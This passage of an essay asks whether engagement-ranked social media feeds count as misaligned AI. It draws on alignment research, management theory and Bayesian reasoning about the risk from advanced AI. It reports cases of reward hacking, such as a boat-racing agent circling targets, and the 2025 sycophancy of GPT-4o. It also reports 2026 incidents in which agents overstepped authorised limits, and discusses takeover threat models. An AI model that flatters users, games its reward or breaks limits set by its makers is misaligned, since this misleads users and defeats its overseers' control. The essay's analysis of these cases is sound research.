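| Users' preferences, as their clicks reveal them (Gabriel) | No | No | Unclear, if the preferences changed | No |
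| Users' interests (Gabriel) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Welfare of designer, users and others affected (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Goals of users, designers and society (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If alignment requires serving users' interests, harm to users is enough to make a feed misaligned. If it requires only following the operator's instructions, a feed is misaligned only when it disobeys them. Evidence about what companies knew and wanted matters only if alignment means doing what the operator wants. Two people can therefore agree on all of that evidence and still disagree about whether the feed was misaligned.

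### Choosing the wrong objective and learning a different one

Korinek and Balwit divide direct alignment into three steps: the principal has to identify its goals, convey them to the system, and get the system to turn them into the right actions. A company that asks its feed for taps when it needs users' loyalty has gone wrong at the beginning. Researchers often call this outer misalignment, and use "inner misalignment" for a failure at the end, when the system learns something other than what its training rewarded.

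Christiano warns against assuming that a system's motives match the objective it was optimised for. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but few people try to have as many descendants as possible.

A feed could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a video service has good reason to choose watch time as its feed's objective. In the training data, the videos people watched longest were nearly all an hour long, so the system learns to recommend long videos rather than the ones each user will watch longest. Then the service becomes popular with commuters who have ten minutes to spare. The system keeps offering them hour-long documentaries, they close the app, and watch time falls.

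In metric error, the requested metric rises while the company loses elsewhere, but when a system has learned a different objective, the metric itself falls once conditions change. Under the four diagnoses, a system that persistently sacrifices the metric it should raise counts as disobedient, even without any cunning.

How likely a feed is to learn a goal its designers didn't intend depends on its design. In a system like X's, the trained model predicts what people will do, and engineers set the objective through the weights they give those predictions. The model can predict badly, but it is unlikely to acquire a goal of its own. Reinforcement learning makes that more likely because it trains the system's choices directly. Some of Krueger and colleagues' programs, for example, learned to seek later rewards although the researchers had set them to ignore the future. According to Jha and colleagues,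 people who worry about AI takeover have in mind this gap between a system's goals and the ones its designers specified. A system that learns the wrong goal is misaligned on most definitions, but the dispute over feeds is mainly about badly chosen metrics.

### Alignment problem or bad management

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think badly chosen metrics are central to the alignment problem. They write that reward misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", so a main task for the field is to design good rewards in spite of it. In one of their examples, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system scored highly by circling a group of targets without ever finishing the race. This is a standard example of misalignment, even though the system did what it was rewarded for doing.

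The opposing view is that managers have always made this mistake. The management scholar Steven Kerr described it in a 1975 article. In the updated version, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, Kerr (1995) observes that most organisms find out what brings rewards and then do it, "often to the virtual exclusion of activities not rewarded". His cases come from politics, war, business and the public sector, according to Talking About Organizations' *Reward Systems*. A company that rewards comments while hoping for friendship fits the pattern. So would a newspaper that paid its editors by the click, and it would probably get clickbait without any AI.

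Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield have an answer to this, though they don't direct it at Kerr. They describe a robot that is rewarded only for moving boxes across a room, so it knocks over a vase in its way. A human mover with an equally narrow contract walks around the vase because she expects to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Law and custom supply the terms that her contract leaves out. Similarly, an editor on a click bonus might still refuse to publish a starvation diet for teenagers. A ranking system lacks these unwritten terms, so the same bad metric can do more damage when software pursues it.

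But the difference is one of degree. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also cite a garage that rewards mechanics for completed repairs, which leads them to mislead customers about what needs repairing even though custom forbids it. The people who run a feed do have access to law and custom, and once they see the harm, it is their job to change the reward.

According to the economics of contracts, strong rewards for an easily measured task draw an agent's effort away from tasks that are harder to measure. It can be better to weaken those rewards, as when a school pays teachers a fixed salary instead of paying for test scores. A feed's operator could likewise give predicted replies less weight than its tests favour, so that harder-to-measure qualities still affect the order of posts.

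Good management in this sense would not satisfy every definition of alignment. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) describes recommender companies moving from clicks towards measures of long-term value, and reports that retention metrics often fail to address addiction and weakened relationships, or make them worse. A company that switched from rewarding clicks to rewarding retention might avoid Kerr's folly completely, because it would be rewarding what it hoped for, and still harm its users.

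Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, reply to Kerr that modern organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that seemingly inconsistent rewards can be a sensible way to do it. A social media company might set its ranking formula to raise engagement and rely on a separate safety team to restrain it. Looking only at the formula would then give a misleading picture of what the company wanted. Whether the arrangement is wise depends on how often the safety team succeeds in restraining the formula.

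### From what a company asked for to what it wanted

A company's executives may want growth this year, while its engineers may want a better score on their team's metric. Its safety staff may want fewer harmful posts, and its shareholders may want a business that lasts. The premise that operators asked for what they wanted leaves out these differences.

Combining their wishes is harder than it looks. Suppose, as an invented example, that three groups with equal votes have to decide what to do about the weight on replies:

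| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | Keep it | Halve it | Remove it |
| Engineers | Halve it | Remove it | Keep it |
| Safety staff | Remove it | Keep it | Halve it |

The safety staff rank halving the weight last because they fear a half measure would end the discussion. Two of the three groups prefer keeping the weight to halving it, two prefer halving it to removing it, and two prefer removing it to keeping it. So whatever the company does, a majority would prefer something else. The Marquis de Condorcet noticed this problem with voting in the eighteenth century. Korinek and Balwit explain that Kenneth Arrow later proved that no general method of combining preferences avoids such problems, except letting one person decide.

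Companies usually let one person decide, so the simplest answer is that the company wanted whatever that person chose. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow economists' distinction between formal authority, the right to make a choice, and real authority, the ability to get that choice carried out. Real authority depends heavily on information. An executive may have the right to set the weight on replies but learn its effects only from the team that runs the tests. If the team shows her only the early results, her approval is weak evidence of what she would have wanted had she seen the rest.

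The objective an operator set is therefore good evidence of what it wanted only if the person who decided had the authority to choose otherwise, knew roughly what the objective's effects were, and had an alternative. Facebook's dispute over reshares comes close to meeting these conditions, although Zuckerberg may still have trusted the measure he was protecting. A weight that an engineer set years earlier and nobody reviewed doesn't meet them.

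Shareholders own the company but rarely hear about ranking weights, so their role is harder to classify. Korinek and Balwit suggest treating a corporation's workers, shareholders and suppliers as a small society, and a system that serves their collective interest as socially aligned at the level of the corporation. By this standard, a feed that earns a product manager a bonus by driving away users is misaligned with the company.

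### Two classifications applied to feeds

In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) sorts harms by how they came about. She drew on more than 200 cases from a public database of AI incidents while working at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In "harm by design", the developer intends the harm. In "AI failure", the system makes errors, malfunctions or gives biased results. In "integration harm", the system works as intended and the harm is a side effect of its use in a particular setting.

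A feed that disobeyed its owner would most naturally count as an AI failure. That was the most common mechanism in a random sample of 200 incidents, appearing in 89 of them. Harm from a flawed metric fits the category of integration harm better, because the software works. Hoffmann puts Amazon's recommender in that category. It promoted products that misinformed people about vaccines while doing its ordinary job of suggesting popular and relevant items.

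Operator's choice is hard to classify as either harm by design or an unintended side effect. Hoffmann's examples of harm by design include online marketplaces accused of rigging their rankings to favour their own products. Such a marketplace gains because its rivals lose, whereas a social media company that tolerates polarisation would be just as happy to earn the same money without it. But if the company knew about the harm, calling it an unintended side effect is too lenient. Hoffmann acknowledges that intention is a spectrum, that some harm comes from reckless disregard of easily foreseeable consequences, and that outsiders seldom see enough of a company's decisions to judge. She therefore treats doubtful cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. That presumption was reasonable for Facebook before its internal documents became public, but it is much weaker now.

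The classification matters because each mechanism has its own remedy. For integration harm, Hoffmann recommends that companies assess a system's effects before deploying it. An assessment helps a company that hasn't noticed the harm, but gives no new information to one that has already accepted it.

Lerman's *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) defines functional misalignment, a category based on feeds, as a mismatch between the predictable behaviour a system optimises for and the human goals its predictions should serve. Lerman gives three causes: quick emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgements, the system's choices shape the behaviour it later learns from, and these effects compound across millions of people. She describes the mismatch as "functional, not intended". By this definition, a system that perfectly predicts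 engagement and then maximises it is misaligned even though it has succeeded at its task.

Functional misalignment reverses the standard of obeying instructions, because it applies only to systems that perform as designed. It covers the operator's choice of objective, errors in the metric, and unforeseen ways of meeting the objective, but not disobedience. It explains why better predictions wouldn't help, since they would only serve the wrong objective more efficiently. But the category is too broad to identify what is peculiar to AI. Lerman extends it to MusicLab, an experiment in which a website ranked unknown songs by downloads. A few songs became hits, largely through early luck, and their quality predicted their success poorly. The ranking didn't learn anything about individual listeners. If a download chart can be misaligned, the word describes a bad way of measuring what people want,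 which was Kerr's subject.

The lawsuits against Meta dispute the "not intended" claim. Lerman's category would apply equally to a company that had never noticed the mismatch and to one that had measured it and carried on. For both, she wants limits on optimisation itself and changes to the incentives that make misalignment the easiest course for any platform competing for attention. The commenter who told Vendrov and Nixon that feeds were a political problem, because they already did what their creators intended, could have asked for the same changes.

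## What the case shows about the risk from advanced AI

People who call the feed misaligned are usually making a point about more capable AI, but they could mean either of two hypotheses. One is that capable AI systems tend to depart from what their operators intend. The other is that companies deploy profitable systems that harm other people, and nobody stops them in time. Both could be true. The first would call for research on getting systems to do what their operators mean, and the second would call for laws, liability and other restraints on the operators.

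### How far one case can move the odds

An observation supports a hypothesis if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Statisticians call the ratio of those two chances the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, shows how to use it:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose that someone gives departure a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, before thinking about feeds. The chances in this table are invented:

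| Observation | Chance if departure is true | Chance if departure is false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeds harmed their users | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Feeds harmed their operators too | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 |

Harm to users leaves the odds at 1 to 4 that capable AI systems tend to become misaligned. A company that earns more when people spend 45 minutes on its feed than when they spend 20 has a reason to build the 45-minute version either way. If feeds also harmed the companies that run them, the odds would triple to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43 per cent, because companies rarely harm themselves on purpose.

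Harm to users can still be evidence of impunity. If harmful feeds have a 0.8 chance of appearing where nobody restrains companies and a 0.4 chance where customers, courts or regulators step in early, then finding harmful feeds doubles the odds of impunity and leaves the odds of departure unchanged.

The record of harm to operators probably doesn't justify tripling the odds. Facebook gained nothing from the weight its ranking gave to the angry reaction, and it lost activity among users whose feeds lacked quality signals. But companies' long-running tests show that ranked feeds as a whole bring people back. These look like the modest errors that any large, profitable business makes. If the chance of such errors were 0.9 with departure and 0.7 without it, someone who started at 20 per cent would move only to 24 per cent.

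An example is even weaker evidence if it was chosen because it went wrong. Suppose companies run 100 widely used learning systems, and each has a 9 per cent chance of failing its operator if departure is true and a 3 per cent chance if it is false. If someone picked one system at random and found that it had failed, the odds that departure is true would triple. But the chance that at least one of the 100 fails is nearly 100 per cent if departure is true and 95 per cent if it is false, so a writer who looks for a failure and finds one has learned almost nothing about whether departure is true. This objection applies less to feeds than to an obscure system, because feeds are among the most widely used AI products and people would have asked how they turned out whether or not they had failed.

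### The feed as a warning

In the passage that zdgroff quotes, Russell remarks on how much damage "a few lines of code" did. His warning about more intelligent systems is most persuasive given how little a ranking system has to work with. Its information about people is mainly records of what they clicked and watched, and it can only choose the next post. A system that understood people and could hold a conversation with them would have many more ways to raise the same metric.

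Some evidence supports extrapolating in this way. Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) describes a study of agents that researchers trained on flawed goals. The more capable agents strayed further from what their designers intended than the less capable ones, and sometimes the gap grew very suddenly. If ranking systems behaved like those agents, the small effects that experimenters find today would be a poor guide to what a stronger system would do.

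No published study yet appears to have shown a live feed changing its users because doing so raised its score, so the feed illustrates Russell's argument but adds little evidence for it. Hadshar's review describes a better-documented case of a harmful proxy, in which developers trained a healthcare screening system to predict the cost of patients' care. Less money was spent on Black patients because they had worse access to care, so the software rated them as less sick than White patients even when they had more chronic illnesses. Researchers could check that error against medical records, but there is no comparable record of a feed's effect on someone's politics.

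Rohin Shah doubts that feeds have done much harm, which would leave little to extrapolate from. In notes on the popular arguments, Shah discusses a podcast interview with Tristan Harris, the campaigner whom Facebook employees had suggested as an expert for their audit. The interviewer pointed out that WhatsApp had bad effects too, although it had neither advertisements nor a recommender, which suggests that advertising and ranking may not be to blame. Harris agreed that WhatsApp was terrible, but Shah thinks he missed the point.

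Harris also treated companies' changes to their products as proof that their critics had been right. Shah replied that loud public complaints would produce changes whether or not the problem was serious. For that reason, the limits on teenagers' use that Meta accepted in its settlement are weak evidence that its critics were right. Shah's objection applies less to Facebook's change to the angry reaction, because the company had its own data on what that reaction was promoting.

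Shah thinks armchair theories about technologies with billions of users are only slightly better than guesses, and he would let even medium-quality data overrule them. He is also unwilling to say there is no problem. Feed experiments have since provided better data, and they found little or no effect on polarisation, which fits his caution fairly well.

This kind of doubt makes an update smaller but doesn't cancel it. In the invented example, someone sure that feeds harmed their operators puts the probability of departure at 43 per cent. Someone sure that they didn't puts it at 11 per cent, because the absence of such harm has a probability of 0.4 if departure is true and 0.8 if it is false. A person who finds both views equally credible ends up halfway between, at 27 per cent, not far above the 20 per cent they started with.

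Shah also expects little about feeds to carry over to advanced AI. In the comments on Vendrov and Nixon's essay, he wrote that most systems trained by reinforcement learning seem to repeat what worked in the past, except possibly those in the largest research projects. If he is right, neither good nor bad behaviour in a feed is much evidence of how advanced AI will behave. Vendrov and Nixon worried that well-aligned recommenders would give the public false confidence. People might then hand more decisions to AI systems, even though the methods that worked for feeds had stopped working for more capable systems.

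### Blaming the company

Narayanan draws a different lesson from feeds than Russell does. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, he and Sayash Kapoor argue that human control will remain central to how people use AI, as it has with earlier technologies. They treat social media as a failure to restrain the companies. Market forces didn't align the companies' revenues with the public good, TikTok pressured its competitors to rely more on recommendations, and regulators were slow to act.

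Narayanan and Kapoor compare social media with transport. When a vehicle fails, investigators can usually trace the harm to the product, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about what social media does to people, so the companies' reputations don't suffer in the same way. Transport has also had more than a century to develop its standards, and in the early decades of the car few people thought manufacturers were responsible for safety. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media.

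They are far more sceptical about catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system acts against the intent of its developer or user with disastrous results. They call this a speculative risk, meaning that its true level may be zero and that research could settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth until further measurements resolved the matter.

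One of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons is that organisations try systems out on minor tasks before trusting them with important ones. A robot ordered to fetch paperclips as fast as possible might take the order literally and steal them or ignore traffic laws, and its owners would then shut it down and redesign it. The feed is an awkward example for this argument. Ranking systems passed repeated tests before reaching billions of users, because the tests measured engagement and the systems were good at producing it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that choosing posts never looked like an important decision, so nobody demanded a stricter test. But that is also a reason to worry, since the next product that looks harmless may escape strict testing too.

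A company can also change a feed for all its users within days, without waiting for anyone to adopt a new technology. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including the claim that advanced AI will be slow to spread. Feeds are some evidence against that claim, though only for products that people already use every day.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the more important risks come from people and organisations who use AI to advance their own interests, a concern close to impunity. They consider these risks extremely serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. A later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, favours making society more resilient over extraordinary government measures, and discusses why governments have been reluctant to invest in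 resilience. If the feeds are evidence of impunity, there is reason to doubt that governments will overcome that reluctance in time.

The science fiction writers Ted Chiang and Charles Stross have put more of the blame on the company. In 2017 each compared corporations to the runaway optimisers in warnings about AI, such as the imaginary machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Chiang suggested that technology executives who describe such a machine are describing how their own companies already pursue growth. Stross called corporations a slow, old form of artificial intelligence. On this view, the feed is a new tool of the corporation, an optimiser that has existed for centuries, and worrying about the software's goals distracts from those of its owner.

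The comparison leaves out some of what holds companies back. Employees can refuse an order or, like Frances Haugen, copy documents for a journalist, and decisions have to wait for meetings. If software took over most of the staff's work, the company would lose many of the people who might have objected, and it would act faster.

Showing that feeds obeyed their owners does not make advanced AI look safe, because the danger then comes from the owner's goals instead of the software's. Suppose, with invented figures, that a feed earns its company $1 billion a year and costs other people $2 billion. A more capable system that was just as obedient might earn $3 billion by costing them $10 billion. The company would prefer the more capable system, and research that made it follow the company's wishes more reliably would make the outcome worse. But harm of this kind is still far from catastrophe.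 Meta's users, its critics and eventually the courts did push back, and a catastrophe would require such pushback to fail.

### Proxies, competition and slow correction

In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano describes how correction could fail, and the first half of his account involves no AI rebellion. Trial and error works best on goals that people can measure quickly. To persuade Bob to vote for Alice, a campaign can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice is much harder, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure goals, because it can try a huge number of strategies.

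People will use proxies for what they care about, such as profit as a measure of what a company does for its customers. Over time, the proxies will stop matching the goals. Companies will raise profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and police forces will raise the public's sense of security by hiding their failures. For a while, people will notice these problems and repair the proxies. Eventually the repairs will become too complicated for unaided human reasoning, and people will leave them to AI systems that also pursue something easy to measure. Any state that slows down will fall behind its rivals economically and militarily.

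The history of feeds contains the main elements of Christiano's story. Engagement was the proxy. Competition put companies that held back at a disadvantage, as the terms of Meta's settlement suggest. Correction was slow, as Facebook's three-year delay over the angry-face reaction shows.

What matters most in the story is how the speed of correction compares with the speed of change. If new harms appear at a steady rate, then on average

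harms awaiting correction = new harms per year × years taken to correct each one

If a company introduces one harmful setting a year and takes three years to correct each, about three will be in force at any time. If AI helps the company introduce ten a year and correction still takes three years, about thirty will be in force. To get back to three, the company would have to correct each one in less than four months.

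We can't tell from the feeds whether correction will keep up as AI advances. Christiano writes that in the short run, people's gradual loss of control would look much like corporate lobbying or ordinary principal-agent problems. A social media company that behaves badly is therefore about as likely in his story as in a world where regulators eventually catch up, so its behaviour is weak evidence for either. The trend in how long companies and regulators take to correct each new generation of products would be more informative. An increase would favour Christiano's story, and a decrease would count against it.

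When people dislike what a metric does to their feeds, some of them leave or complain, which gives the company a motive to change the metric, as YouTube did when clickbait became widespread on the site. On this argument, a feed that users resent will not last, because the resentment that critics cite as evidence of misalignment will push the company to change it.

The argument works for problems that users can see and trace to the feed. A reader who is shown only opinions like her own may enjoy her feed and have no complaint, but other people may notice what has happened to her, and journalists and politicians may then put pressure on the company. But if a feed slowly shortened people's attention spans and everyone blamed their age or their jobs, no customer would ask for a different metric. A company that responds to complaints will tend to fix only the problems people notice. Christiano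 makes the related point that if people are good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to prepare for something worse.

### A chatbot that flattered its users

A ChatGPT update offers a test of this pattern outside social media feeds. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. Users soon found that the chatbot praised almost anything they said, a behaviour AI researchers call sycophancy. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it answered that the idea had potential. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

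OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the flattery arose. In one stage of training, several reward signals rate the model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to give highly rated ones. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts, much as X sets the weights in its feed. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

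A small change in how the signals are weighted can be enough to make training favour flattery. In an example with invented numbers, the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the button signal gives the honest answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If the button signal counts for 30 per cent of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.68 to 0.62. If it counts for 40 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 0.66 to 0.64.

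OpenAI ran an A/B test of the update with a small number of users, and they liked it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that people were also more likely to return to the new version daily. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022.

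Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that before the launch, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that the new version was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. OpenAI put its favourable numbers ahead of these impressions, a decision it has since called wrong. After the launch, some of ChatGPT's most vocal users objected. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that AI experts and former executives did too.

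By OpenAI's standard, the April launch was a metric error, and the company corrected it far faster than Facebook corrected its weighting of the angry face. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback and promises to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. It isn't clear that this would be enough, because the flattering version also did well on daily return, though only in a short test.

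OpenAI's next decision is harder to call an error. The version it restored was one of those that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just called too sycophantic. Going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The cases don't show how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway. But OpenAI's staff had debated the danger of emotional dependence on chatbots in 2020, when the companion app Replika ran on the company's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, said that some of the harm had been foreseen.

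In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which flattered people less and pushed back against delusions. Outside experts judged it safer, but some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that competition was fiercer than ever. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. Altman said that month OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues, and the company let people choose a friendlier personality for the chatbot.

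In April, customer pressure helped to remove a version whose flattery was obvious and embarrassing. By October it was pushing OpenAI back towards warmth, which some users wanted and which had been part of the problem. Listening to customers won't reliably correct sycophancy, because many of them enjoy it. The October goals show that OpenAI was again judging a chatbot by how often people came back, after the spring's experience with that measure, though they don't show that it had accepted a known harm.

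The GPT-4o episode is somewhat better evidence than the feeds of an AI system departing from its company's aims, because the update went against OpenAI's written rules and damaged its reputation. It also involves a different company and kind of product, so it adds more than another Facebook document would. But GPT-4o did what its training rewarded, and OpenAI rolled back the update in about a day once it decided to.

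### Agents that went beyond their instructions

Neither the feeds nor GPT-4o broke an explicit limit and then stopped its operators from enforcing it. Evidence on whether AI systems would do so comes from other cases. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases in which AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, had gone beyond what their makers had authorised. Both companies paused some of their work in response.

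These cases bear directly on disobedience because the agents crossed a limit. An investigator would still have to rule out ordinary faults, such as a badly configured test that left a real target within an agent's reach. It can also be hard to say what an agent was pursuing. Christiano writes that there is no clean line between a proxy breaking down completely and a system that was never pursuing the proxy. An agent that breaks into a computer to get a better score may be doing what its training rewarded, even though its makers had told it that computer was off limits.

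An AI system can also cross a limit without seeking power. Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence found no public example of a misaligned AI system seeking power, and the 2026 incidents are not necessarily examples either. But they do make the case for misalignment less dependent on feeds. When feeds were the main real-world example of AI systems departing from what their owners wanted, a critic could remove much of that case by showing that the feeds had obeyed their owners. A critic would now have to explain the agents' behavior in the 2026 incidents as well.

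The companies that paused their own work after an incident behaved better, at least for a time, than we would expect if companies could act with impunity. But they had a strong interest of their own in not losing control of their agents. A company that keeps a user scrolling past midnight has no similar reason to stop, so the feeds remain better evidence of what companies do when other people bear the harm.
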